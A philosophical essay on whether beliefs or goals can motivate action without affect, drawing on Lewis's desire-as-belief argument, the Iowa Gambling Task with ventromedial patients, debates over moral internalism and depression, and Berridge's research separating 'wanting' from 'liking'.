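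Huw Price replied in 1989 that Ruth's desire should match the probability that a new roof is good given that she gets one. This probability, P(G | A), is 1/2 before the neighbour's remark, after it, and when she learns that the committee has bought the roof. Price's proposal removes the contradiction, but he has to give up the simple idea that wanting something is believing that it is good. Ruth's desire now depends on how her beliefs about getting a roof and about its being good are related, and Lewis had shown in earlier work on conditionals that a conditional probability can't in general be the probability of a single proposition.

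Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that how much a rational person wants something matches its expected goodness. He thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this. *Desire Expectation Invariance* defends a similar view and argues that it also rescues a form of desire-as-belief that allows for many levels of goodness. Levels are useful anyway, since people often want something badly because they think it might be wonderful, not because they are confident it is good. But if Humeans can accept the view too, accepting it doesn't settle whether beliefs alone can motivate.

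Hájek and Pettit keep the original equation but let the proposition G change with the person's state of mind. Suppose that when Ruth calls a new roof good, she means that she approves of it or that it meets her standards. The neighbour's remark changes her beliefs and may change her attitudes, so it may also change what she means by "good". If it does, 2/3 is the probability of what she meant before the remark.

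Hájek and Pettit have to give up the idea that "good" picks out the same thing for everyone. If Ruth says a new roof would be good and her neighbour says it wouldn't, each may be correctly reporting their own attitude, and it is hard to see what they disagree about. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat such a difference as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. They think the reply works better for "right" than for "good", because it is fairly plausible that the right thing for Ruth to do depends on what she has grounds to expect. Lewis had foreseen this way out and thought it too easy for an anti-Humean to celebrate. It would disappoint those who hoped that one set of moral facts could move every rational being.

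According to Bradley and List, anti-Humeans can keep both Lewis's assumption and the equation if they treat beliefs about facts and beliefs about values as entirely independent, and consider only what happens when people learn facts. The neighbour's remark then falls outside the theory, because it connects what the committee will do with whether a new roof is a good idea. This saves the equation for a limited set of cases, but it means that facts can no longer count as evidence about what is good. People rely on such evidence all the time, for instance when they take a careful friend's choice of builder as a sign that the builder is good.

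Anti-Humeans can instead allow facts to be evidence of value and give up the assumption that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. After what Ruth's neighbour told her, the news that the committee has bought a new roof is a bad sign, so she may reasonably become less keen on having one. Price could answer that Ruth should have allowed for this already, because the only new roof on offer was one that this committee would buy. How much Ruth wants a new roof can sensibly be measured either before or after allowing for what the purchase would tell her. This suggests that Lewis has refuted one way of measuring desire against belief rather than anti-Humeanism as a whole.

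Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's argument depends on an assumption that his own principles show to be false. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) proves a stronger version of Lewis's result but also identifies several ways to avoid its conclusion, including the reply that it applies only to impossibly idealised agents.

Even if Lewis's argument works, it is only about whether the strength of a belief and the strength of a desire can stay equal in a perfectly rational person. It doesn't show that a belief can't cause a desire or an action. A gas flame can boil a pan of water without the two ever being at the same temperature, and Ruth's belief that she ought to go could likewise get her out of her chair without matching the strength of any desire. The argument doesn't support Carruthers either, since it doesn't involve affect and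 Lewis thought that cold desires could move people.

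## Do people who judge without feeling fail to act on their judgement?

If Carruthers is right, people who keep their value beliefs but lose the accompanying affect should stop acting on those beliefs. Some patients with brain damage seem to fit this prediction. Most of them have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes.

The best-known case is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994) and scientific papers call E.V.R. Surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was in his thirties. Afterwards he was still clever and well informed, but he couldn't keep a job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. He told Damasio all this calmly, as if it had happened to someone else, and said that things which used to stir him no longer did. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to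 human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he got a perfect score on a test in which people must work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. He also answered questions about ethical dilemmas and social problems about as well as healthy people do.

Elliot started businesses and got married, whereas some patients with damage deeper in the brain may sit for hours doing nothing. In the same book, Damasio describes offering a patient with damage similar to Elliot's two dates for his next appointment. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and left.

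Carruthers would expect something like this, since he thinks we make choices through affect but don't need it to carry them out. But the patient also took on a goal as soon as someone suggested it, with no sign that the second date had started to seem attractive. The story is therefore better evidence for Carruthers' claim that goals can motivate action without affect than for his claim that we form goals through affect.

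### Four decks of cards

Elliot's bad decisions were obvious in his life but didn't show up in laboratory tests, so Bechara and colleagues designed a card game to reproduce them, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much profit as she can. She turns over one card at a time, choosing any of four decks each time. Every card pays her something, but some also carry a penalty, which she finds out about only after turning the card. The game ends after 100 cards, although nobody tells her this in advance.

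| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D, but they lose the player $25 per card on average, while C and D gain $25. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists deck C card by card, and none of the first ten cards leaves the player worse off, because the early penalties only cancel the gain. Players can't work out the exact averages as they play. The researchers asked some healthy people with superior memories to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they couldn't give a figure for each deck.

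The experiment compared E.V.R. and six other patients who had ventromedial damage and a history of poor decisions with 44 healthy people and nine patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all four decks, went back to A and B for a while, presumably because those decks paid more, and then moved to C and D. The nine patients with other damage did just as well, although several had poor memories. E.V.R. and the other six also began by sampling every deck, but they kept returning to A and B and took more cards from them than from the good decks, C and D.

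They didn't improve with practice. E.V.R. played no better when retested after a month, 24 hours later, and six months after that, whereas healthy players improved. *Failure to learn from repeated mistakes* (2012) reports the same contrast over six years of repeated testing.

Losing money seemed to bother these patients. After a large loss they avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but they went back to it sooner. In a version of the game with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the penalties influenced them more than the rewards. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad, and that immediate prospects controlled what they did.

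Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, point out a difficulty with this conclusion. In the original game, the penalty comes on the same card as the gain, so the next card from C or D is worth more on average than the next card from the other decks. Someone who cared only about the next card should still choose C or D. The patients may therefore have cared about the right things but misjudged what the next card was worth.

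### Sweating before a bad card

Damasio's own explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When someone considers an option, she has an emotional reaction that she has learned to associate with its likely outcome, and this reaction marks the option as good or bad. The reaction may occur in the body or only in the brain areas that represent the body, and she need not be conscious of it. On this hypothesis, patients with ventromedial damage can describe what will probably happen if they choose deck A, but they don't have the negative reaction that would warn them against it.

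*Descartes' Error* had already set out the theory when *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reported the crucial experiment. To look for the alarm, Bechara's group measured the skin conductance of ten healthy people and six patients as they played the card game. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly. The researchers stopped the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they thought was going on.

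Everyone, including the patients, had a skin response after winning or losing money. The healthy players also began to have one in the few seconds before taking a card from a bad deck. This anticipatory response started before they could say that those decks were risky. They first suspected this at around card 50, and most could explain why by about card 80. The patients never developed the anticipatory response.

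Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad and described them correctly, but kept choosing from them. Three of the healthy players never worked it out but chose well anyway. The researchers concluded that people can know the right strategy and still fail to follow it if they lack the emotional signal.

This result is the closest the experiment comes to showing belief without motivation, and it depends on three patients. They had some affect, since they reacted when they won and lost, but they didn't react to a card they were only thinking of turning. That fits Carruthers' account of prospection rather well, because he thinks people decide by responding to imagined outcomes. But the patients only show what happens when someone decides without anticipatory affect, not without any affect.

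Skin conductance also can't show whether an option seems good or bad, because it measures arousal, which rises with both dread and excitement. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues (2002), who changed the game so that the good decks had the more variable results. Healthy players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks and still preferred them. They may have been sweating in response to uncertainty rather than to a bad option. Damasio's group replied that in the changed game the response reflected a positive state. If so, players must have some other way to tell whether their sweating is a warning or an encouragement, and as Maia and McClelland point out, Damasio's group had produced no evidence of what that is.

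### What healthy players know

Maia and McClelland also doubted that healthy players make good choices before they know why. The 1997 experiment had asked players to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such broad questions, especially things they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland therefore put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group had to rate each deck, estimate what they would win or lose from it on average, and choose one deck to keep for the rest of the game.

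Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice. Decks A and B do better at the start, so calling a student unwise for preferring them after ten cards made little sense. Under the new definition, a choice was good if it came from either of the two decks that had paid that student best so far.

Each time the game stopped for questions, most students could identify one of their best decks. Almost every student who was choosing well could also give estimates of gains and losses that would justify the choice. Only two students ever combined good choices and a correct preference with estimates that didn't support them on either measure. One of them was choosing more or less at random, and the other could explain her preference in words.

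We therefore don't need to suppose that an unconscious feeling guided the healthy players. But Maia and McClelland grant that they haven't shown that conscious knowledge guided the players either. A student who knows that deck C is good may choose it because she knows this, or because the thought of deck A makes her uneasy.

The students identified the best decks more reliably than they chose from them. Those who answered the detailed questions took only about 64 of their 100 cards from decks C and D. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) treat this gap as further evidence that knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions, even in healthy people. Maia and McClelland think that some students may have been exploring or taking risks, which seems enough to explain the gap, since the money wasn't real and students had little reason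 not to try another card from deck B.

In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues also say that their hypothesis is about an emotional signal, which a player might have with or without conscious knowledge of the decks, so how much players consciously know was never the central issue. They then ask why the patients who knew that a deck was bad didn't sweat, if that knowledge is what makes healthy players sweat.

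Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might have broken a connection somewhere between the patients' knowledge and both their choices and their bodily reactions. Someone who thinks that beliefs motivate directly can use this answer. In a healthy player, the belief that deck A is bad might act on her choice through the ventromedial cortex, and the sweating might be a side effect. Damage there would stop both effects, and a patient would know which deck was bad without acting on that knowledge, even though affect had never played a part in the choice.

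### Learning to change course

A player who starts with deck B wins $100 again and again before losing $1,250 at about the ninth card. To do well, she has to give up a deck that had been paying well. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, argue that patients with ventromedial damage fail to do this because they are slow at reversal learning, which means changing an established response when it is no longer rewarded.

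Fellows and Farah reordered the cards within each deck so that A and B no longer looked attractive at the start, but kept the gains and losses the same. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, also do badly at the original game, but a problem with reversal didn't explain their scores. *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002), which compared patients with four kinds of frontal damage, had already found that dorsolateral damage could impair performance. Keeping track of several decks is hard, so people can do badly at this game for reasons unrelated to emotion.

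Edmund Rolls and colleagues tested reversal learning more simply in 1994. They showed patients one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. Touching one pattern earned a point, and touching the other lost one. Once the patients had learned this, the researchers switched which pattern earned the point. Patients with damage low in the frontal lobes could often say that the rule had changed, but they kept touching the pattern that now lost a point. So the gap between what patients say and what they do also appears outside the Iowa game, and explaining the game by reversal learning still leaves that gap to be explained.

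Bechara and colleagues reply that reversal needs an emotional signal, because something has to make the player stop. They add that many patients with ventromedial damage do very well on the card-sorting test, which also requires people to abandon a rule that used to work. These patients can change course when they lose, but they seem to follow the latest result too closely. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* also describes this pattern in its review of lesion studies. This is a reasonable objection to reversal learning as a complete explanation, but it doesn't show that the stop signal is emotional, since a brain could lower its estimate of a deck's value without any displeasure.

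Patients with pure autonomic failure can help test whether the bodily reactions matter. The nerves that control their sweating, heart rate and blood pressure degenerate, so strong emotions no longer produce the usual bodily changes. Heims and colleagues (2004) found that these patients did no worse than healthy people at the Iowa game. Damasio can reply that their brains still simulated the missing reactions, which his theory allows, but evidence from sweating then matters much less to the theory. The result is compatible with Carruthers' view, because he thinks of valence as a signal in the brain, which could guide a choice without causing a bodily reaction.

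The Iowa game is still widely used, and *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a recent review, calls it a clinically validated tool. It can help a doctor detect poor decision making without showing what causes it. According to Dunn and Lawrence, evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis comes largely from this one game. Bechara's group disagree and say their main evidence is the patients themselves, who were intelligent but had impaired emotions before they played it.

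### Inert, outweighed or miscounted

The belief that deck A loses money is an ordinary belief about some cards. Humeans would expect it to combine with a patient's desire to win and lead her to another deck, so they too have to explain why a patient who knows that deck A loses money keeps choosing it. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a value belief can motivate someone who has no relevant desire. It is a better test of how people choose between options when they already have a goal.

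It also raises a problem for Carruthers, who thinks that a goal can guide action without affect. These patients had the goal of winning and knew how to pursue it. Carruthers could reply that each card needs a fresh decision, which affect has to settle. That may be right, but then a goal could guide action without affect only when little remains to be decided. Ruth can carry out her intention to go downstairs without affect because she has no reason to weigh options along the way. E.V.R.'s perfect score on the sorting test fits this reply, because he had nothing left to weigh once he had found the rule.

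The patients' belief may instead have motivated them, but too weakly to change their choices. Knowing that deck A loses money might push a patient away from it a little, while the memory of her $100 wins pulls her back more strongly. A healthy player feels the same pull, but her unease about deck A adds to the push. If so, beliefs can motivate action on their own, and affect only strengthens that motivation.

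To test this, researchers could compare patients who have worked out which decks are bad with patients who haven't. If the belief motivates at all by itself, those who have it should choose slightly better. The 1997 experiment had three patients in each group, far too few to detect a small difference. The results with the shuffled decks support this explanation to some extent, because patients chose well once the early attraction of A and B was gone. But they might have learned from each win and loss, without using any belief about the decks.

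The damage may also have distorted the patients' sense of what each option was worth, in which case they could choose badly while still caring a great deal about the outcome. In *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, Fellows (2007) approaches the region through the economics of decision making. Fellows and Farah (2007) reported that patients with ventromedial damage were unusually inconsistent even in simple preferences that involved no gambling. A patient might prefer A to B and B to C, but then prefer C to A.

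If that is the main problem, the patients' valuing is itself impaired, so they don't show that accurate beliefs about value fail to move people. Carruthers would probably welcome this explanation, since he thinks valuing an option consists in responding to it with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. But then he can't also use the patients as evidence that valuing is affective, because damage to the ventromedial cortex would cause the same difficulties if that region kept a running estimate of value without any feeling.

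The miscounting explanation seems to fit most of the results. It accounts for the patients' dependence on recent outcomes, their inconsistent preferences and their success with the shuffled decks. It explains less well why a patient who can say that a deck is bad doesn't act on that judgement. To explain that, we must also suppose that his stated judgement fails to guide his choice, and the experiments don't show whether affect normally connects the two.

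### Acquired sociopathy

Elliot also became important in moral philosophy's dispute over motivational internalism. Wang's *In Defense of Emotion-Based Approach to Moral Motivation* (2023) explains this as the view that sincerely judging that you ought to do something is enough to give you some motivation to do it, even if other motives outweigh it. In Wang's example, Nancy watches a documentary about ocean pollution, judges that it is wrong to use disposable cups carelessly, and starts carrying a reusable one. An internalist thinks her judgement was enough to motivate her, while an externalist thinks she also needed something else, such as a desire to help the environment or to look progressive.

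Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients like Elliot refute internalism. Damasio's group had called their condition "acquired sociopathy", because adults who used to be responsible start to behave in ways that harm themselves and their families. Roskies points out that the patients still answer moral questions much as other people do. They learned words like "wrong" in the normal way before their injuries, so it is hard to deny that they understand those words. Yet they often fail to act as they say people should, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies takes the missing response as evidence that their moral beliefs give them no motivation at all, rather than a motivation that something else outweighs.

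Brain damage in infancy has different effects from damage in adulthood. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, describe a patient who had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months old. He recovered well, but by nine he generally lacked motivation and had few dealings with other children. Patients with such early damage tend to grow up with poor moral reasoning as well as poor behaviour, whereas Elliot's reasoning seemed normal. The region may therefore matter more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it. This helps Roskies, because it suggests that Elliot really held the beliefs he expressed.

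Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that Roskies had considered the wrong kind of judgement. They take internalism to be about judgements like "I ought to help this man now", which a person makes about her own situation while she is in it. The tests mostly asked what someone should do in an imaginary situation. Elliot might have answered those questions well but failed to judge, in a real situation, that he himself ought to do something. Kennett and Fine also doubt that the patients' problem is specifically moral, since much of what goes wrong in their lives is imprudence.

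Elliot's own words support this reply. After suggesting plenty of sensible ways to deal with an imaginary problem, he told Damasio that he still wouldn't know what to do. Someone who says that hasn't reached a judgement about what to do, so he can't be failing to act on it.

Wang discusses a view of Linda Zagzebski's that would explain why laboratory questions miss the problem. Zagzebski thinks that when we see someone's behaviour as rude, or a person in front of us as pitiful, our judgement expresses an emotion. More abstract judgements need not involve any feeling. A student in a philosophy seminar can say, without feeling anything, that we shouldn't interfere in other people's lives unless they harm someone. If the patients kept their abstract judgements but lost the emotional kind, they would do well in an interview but badly at home. Internalism could still be true of the emotional judgements,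 but this wouldn't support the view that belief motivates without affect.

The patients' moral judgements are also somewhat abnormal. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with ventromedial damage. The patients were much more willing than other people to approve of directly harming one person to save several. They answered less troubling questions much as others did. Damage that reduces feeling in decisions seems to change what people judge to be right, at least in hard cases, as well as whether they act on their judgements.

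Roskies' use of skin responses is the weakest part of the argument. In the Iowa game, patients with no anticipatory skin response still turned over 100 cards, so a person can be motivated without one. If Roskies replied that the patients' moral beliefs, unlike their interest in the game, had no motivating force, the evidence would have to come from their behaviour, which has other possible explanations. A patient who neglects his family may be failing to plan, or may want something else more.

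The card game is a partial answer to Kennett and Fine, because three patients judged the decks in front of them and chose badly a moment later. But those judgements were about how to win play money. Researchers would need patients who sincerely say "I ought to do this now" about something moral and make no attempt to do it to have a clear case against internalism. The evidence from acquired sociopathy doesn't include enough cases like that.

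### Depression and listlessness

Being unable to face something that you can see is worth doing is much more common than brain damage. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that tiredness, illness, apathy and despair can leave a person with less and less desire to pursue something, even though she doesn't think it has become any less good. Alfred Mele gave a more detailed example in 1996. A woman has looked after her ailing uncle for years because she believes she ought to. Then her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she becomes severely depressed. Mele thinks we can imagine that she still believes she ought to help her uncle but has no motivation at all to do it.

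An internalist might say that she has a little motivation, which her exhaustion outweighs. Perhaps she would get up if someone rang to say that her uncle had fallen. Or the internalist might say that she no longer believes she ought to help, and only repeats what she used to think. Each reply will be true of some depressed people, but it isn't plausible that every depressed person must fit one or the other.

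Michael Smith argues more carefully that moral judgements motivate people insofar as those people are practically rational, and that depression can interfere with this. Like Pigden with his mantis, Roskies objects that such replies risk becoming empty. Smith needs to explain what has gone wrong with the depressed woman without just repeating that her judgement doesn't move her.

Even if Mele's example is possible, it shows only that a belief about what one ought to do doesn't always motivate, which Gregory already allows in the case of the smoker who knows she should quit. The belief of the woman in Mele's example may have been enough to motivate her before the crash, and depression may have interfered with whatever normally leads from belief to action.

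It is also unclear that the woman lacks affect. Depressed people often feel guilt, dread and misery, and she may feel terrible about leaving her uncle alone. If so, she has both a value belief and the relevant unpleasant affect, yet she still stays in bed. Carruthers would have to explain why this affect doesn't get her up.

He could do it with the simple model of value, likelihood and effort that he relies on. Suppose helping her uncle is still worth 10 to her, but she now thinks she has only a one in ten chance of doing him any good, and the effort of getting dressed and driving to his house seems to count 5 against going. The value of going is then 0.1 × 10 − 5 = −4, so she won't go, even though his welfare matters to her as much as ever. Her hopelessness is a belief about likelihood, and her dread of the effort is affect. Depression changes both at once, so we can't learn from it what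 would happen if affect alone disappeared.

People who show little emotion don't necessarily feel little, so flattened affect isn't clearly a purer case of judgement without feeling. In 1993, Ann Kring and colleagues showed emotional films to people with schizophrenia. Their faces moved less than other people's, but they reported feeling at least as much emotion. So a flat voice or a blank face doesn't show that a patient feels nothing, and neither does Elliot's calm account of his ruined career.

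Behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, bears more directly on what Carruthers says about goals. A therapist helps the patient plan ordinary activities, such as a walk on Tuesday morning, and the patient tries to carry out the plan whether or not she feels like it. Many people manage this even when they expect no pleasure from the activity, and their mood often improves afterwards. They may be acting on a plan that doesn't appeal to them at the time, or they may want to get better or avoid disappointing the therapist, and the therapist can't easily tell which.

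## Can goals arise and persist without pleasure or displeasure?

Laboratory tasks can show more clearly than therapy whether a plan motivates people by itself, because researchers choose the goal and can change what depends on achieving it. These tasks are relevant to both parts of Carruthers' view, that affect forms our goals and that those goals then motivate action without it.

### Plans and instructions

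The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes an ordinary intention, such as "I'll ring my mother this week", from an if-then plan, such as "When I've washed up on Sunday, I'll ring my mother". In 2006 he and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that if-then plans had a medium to large effect on whether people achieved their goals. Gollwitzer thinks this is because the plan links the action to a situation in advance, so the person doesn't have to decide again when the situation arises. If Carruthers is right that affect moves people by settling their decisions, it should play little part when they act on an if-then plan.

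Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) tested such plans in people whose frontal lobe damage often made it hard for them to control their actions by deliberate effort. The participants watched numbers appear on a screen and pressed a button for some of them, while also working on a second task. Those who had planned to press especially fast if a particular number appeared did respond faster to it, even when the second task was demanding.

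This suggests that a plan can start an action without much deliberate control, but it doesn't show that a plan can do so without affect. The experiment was about effort and attention, and there is no evidence that these patients felt nothing. Pressing a button when a certain number appears is also rather like a habit, and all sides agree that habits can run without a current motive.

A study of apathy by Schmidt and colleagues (2008) is more useful. Its 13 patients had damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that include the striatum, on both sides of the brain. People with this damage may do almost nothing when left alone but behave fairly normally when someone prompts them. In one task, the researchers told the patients how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, the patients saw a sum of money and could win more of it by squeezing harder. The comparison patients had Parkinson's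 disease and weren't taking their medication.

The patients with basal ganglia damage did as well as the comparison group when told how hard to squeeze, but when they squeezed for money, they used about the same force whatever the sum. Yet their skin responses to the money were normal, which suggests that the larger sums did excite them. The researchers concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' evaluation of a reward from the force they used to get it.

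The instruction evidently affected the patients' grip through a mechanism that the money couldn't activate. This fits Carruthers' claim that a goal can control action without affect. It is harder to reconcile with Shenhav's view that people follow instructions because of how it would feel to do the task well or badly. Shenhav could say that the patients were uneasy about disappointing the researchers, but he would then have to explain why this unease affected their grip when excitement about money didn't.

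But the patients still had affect, and it may have helped them follow the instruction in a way the skin measurements couldn't detect. The study also doesn't explain how they came to adopt the researchers' goal. Like the man who accepted the second date as soon as Damasio suggested it, they seem to have taken on someone else's goal with little trouble, although they rarely formed goals of their own.

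### "Wanting" and "liking"

Extra dopamine, a brain chemical, makes animals pursue rewards harder but doesn't make the rewards more pleasant. Holton and Berridge (2013) explain in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* that rats still show pleasure at sweet tastes when researchers suppress their dopamine. People with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, also give sugar normal ratings. These findings count against the earlier view that dopamine produces pleasure, which researchers held because addictive drugs raise its level and animals will work hard for those drugs.

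Berridge therefore separates "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, from "wanting", a pull towards a reward or something that signals it. Researchers measure "liking" in rats by movements of the face and paws, such as sticking out the tongue after a sweet taste. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) locates "liking" in a few small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, which respond to opioids and some other chemicals but not to dopamine. "Wanting" depends on much larger dopamine circuits. He uses quotation marks because either process can be unconscious, and because "wanting" differs from ordinary, goal-based wanting, which relies on memory and beliefs about what an action will achieve.

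*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed how quickly "wanting" can change. The researchers pushed a metal lever into each rat's chamber and then squirted water three times as salty as the sea into its mouth. The rats soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that caused their first craving for salt. The next day, they brought back the lever without any salty water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day.

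Memories of pleasure can't explain this, since the rats had only ever found the salty water disgusting. Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which the current state of the brain adds to the value that the rat has learned. If we leave out rewards expected later, it is:

pull of the lever = r + log κ

Here r is the learned value, and κ stands for the state of the brain. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals r. If r is −3 and the craving raises κ to 100, the natural logarithm of κ is about 4.6, and the pull becomes +1.6. Multiplying r by κ wouldn't work, because that would make the lever even more repulsive.

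More than 80 per cent of these rats also showed "liking" reactions to the lever before they had tasted any salt in their new state, so this isn't quite a case of "wanting" without "liking". *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* confirms that a craving for salt increases both. Carruthers could therefore say that the lever made the rats think of salt, that the thought was now pleasant, and that this pleasure drew them to the lever.

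### The shock rod

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats seek out a rod that gave them electric shocks. They used a virus to make neurons in the rats' central amygdala respond to light, and turned on a laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Ordinary rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept away and often kicked bedding at it. The laser rats kept returning and received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Most of them also nibbled or chewed the rod. When the researchers hid it behind a barrier, all five rats they tested climbed over to reach it.

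The shocks still seemed to hurt, because the rats flinched at each one. When the researchers stopped using the laser, most of the rats quickly lost interest in the rod, and some began to kick bedding at it. The rats don't seem to have been seeking the laser itself, because most wouldn't work to turn it on when it came without a shock, and a nearly identical rod that gave them the laser but no shocks didn't attract them.

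The same laboratory has since repeated the result. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) report that the laser rats received about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for ordinary rats. More of these rats would work for the laser alone, but those that wouldn't were still strongly attracted to the rod. Any of the rats could have turned on the laser without a shock by hovering near the rod, but none did.

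Warlow and colleagues think this may be the strongest demonstration so far of "wanting" in the complete absence of "liking". But a flinch shows only that the rat dislikes the shock, and the researchers think the rats "wanted" the rod rather than the shocks, since some briefly held back a paw as if to avoid being hurt. A rat might take some pleasure in sniffing the rod while hating the shocks, much as someone can enjoy stroking a cat that scratches. One piece of evidence against this is an earlier experiment in which the same kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar harder without increasing their "liking" for it.

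### Wanting a drug without enjoying it

Holton and Berridge think something similar happens in addiction. Some people take a drug again long after withdrawal is over, although they see nothing good in it and don't expect to enjoy it. People who have come through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug than people who never started. If addiction were an ordinary choice made in ignorance or to avoid withdrawal, they should be the least likely to take it.

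Habit doesn't explain this well either. A habit is most likely to take over when people are thinking about something else, whereas addicts are in most danger when they are thinking about the drug. Holton and Berridge conclude that an addictive desire works more like an intention than an ordinary desire. It leads fairly directly to action unless something stops it, rather than being one consideration to weigh against others. But people can often resist it, at least for a while. Smokers wait until their flight lands, and pilots who would lose their jobs if they failed a random drug test are remarkably good at quitting.

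An addict who expects no pleasure from a drug may still be motivated by displeasure, because a craving can be horrible and taking the drug may end it. Berridge argues that relief from unpleasant urges explains less behaviour than people think. Dogs that received all their daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. In experiments in the 1960s, rats would often work to switch on electrodes that made them start eating, which would be odd if the urge to eat were mainly unpleasant.

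These are good reasons to doubt that relief is the main motive, but they don't show that a craving involves no affect. Most people describe craving as a felt desire, and an addict who can't get the drug may become very upset. Berridge also mentions experiments in which cocaine users chose cocaine over salt water even when the dose was too weak for them to feel, but he uses these to show that affect can be unconscious, not that motivation can occur without it. Addiction shows fairly clearly that people can pursue something without enjoying it or expecting to, but it doesn't settle whether they can do so without any affect.

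One of Berridge's examples involves a much more ordinary goal. Doctors in Germany implanted an electrode in a man's nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. When they first turned it on, he remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral, and said he was planning to go. He went the next day. The stimulation seems to have given him a new goal, or at least turned an idle thought into one. We don't know whether the thought of the cathedral also became pleasant, which is the detail that would matter most to Carruthers.

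### Tasting the food again

Experiments on incentive learning, the process by which an animal learns the value of an outcome, bear more directly on how goals form. In the early 1990s, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar water, then made them ill to give them an aversion to it. The rats were later given the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. Rats that had tasted the sugar water since their illness pressed less than rats that hadn't, which kept pressing even though they would have found the sugar water disgusting.

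The same thing happens when a food becomes more attractive. Rats that learned to press a lever for a new food while they were full didn't press more when they were hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Dickinson describes a similar experience of his own. On holiday in Sicily, he ate some watermelon and was later ill from drinking too much wine. The next day he went looking for more watermelon, and didn't discover that it now disgusted him until he tasted it.

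The rats may have formed a goal without prospection. If they had imagined the sugar water and responded as they would to the real thing, they would have been disgusted and stopped. Instead, the lever seems to have brought back the goal of getting sugar water because sugar water had been good in the past. Carruthers suggested this interpretation in an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, which he dropped because it overlapped with work by Holton and Berridge. He asks readers to cite them instead.

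Dickinson and Balleine think a rat can know that a lever produces sugar water, but learns whether sugar water is worth pursuing from how it feels to drink some. In an experiment published in 1995, they and a colleague gave some rats an anti-sickness drug before letting them taste the sugar water again. These rats later worked harder for it than rats that had tasted it without the drug. Tasting the sugar water apparently made rats less willing to work for it only if they also felt sick.

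The two readings are compatible, because one is about the moment when the goal becomes active and the other is about where its value came from. Together they suggest a modified version of Carruthers' account, in which affect would still be necessary for the goal but might have occurred at a meal last week, with no affective decision when the goal formed. This is enough to support distal dependence, but it conflicts with the idea that animals always form a new goal by responding affectively to the options in front of them.

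A third possibility is that the rat imagines the sugar water and enjoys it, because its illness hasn't yet changed how it remembers the taste. Dickinson may likewise have looked forward to his watermelon. If so, affect did form the goal at the time, but the affect was out of date. Researchers can't rule this out by counting lever presses, but they might learn more by filming the rats' faces as they approach the lever.

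It is also unclear how much of this applies to people, who can learn that something tastes bad without tasting it. If a neighbour tells Ruth that the wine has turned to vinegar, she will probably lose interest in it at once. The news may make the thought of the wine unpleasant, or she may drop the goal of having a glass without feeling any displeasure. The experiments with rats can't distinguish these explanations, because rats can't learn by being told that their sugar water has gone off.

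### Is "wanting" a kind of affect?

Chalmers uses Berridge's work to argue that motivation doesn't require affect. He says the contrast between "wanting" and "liking" is "really a distinction between motivation and affect", and that each can occur without the other. If this is right, the rats at the shock rod were motivated without affect, and Vulcans are more plausible.

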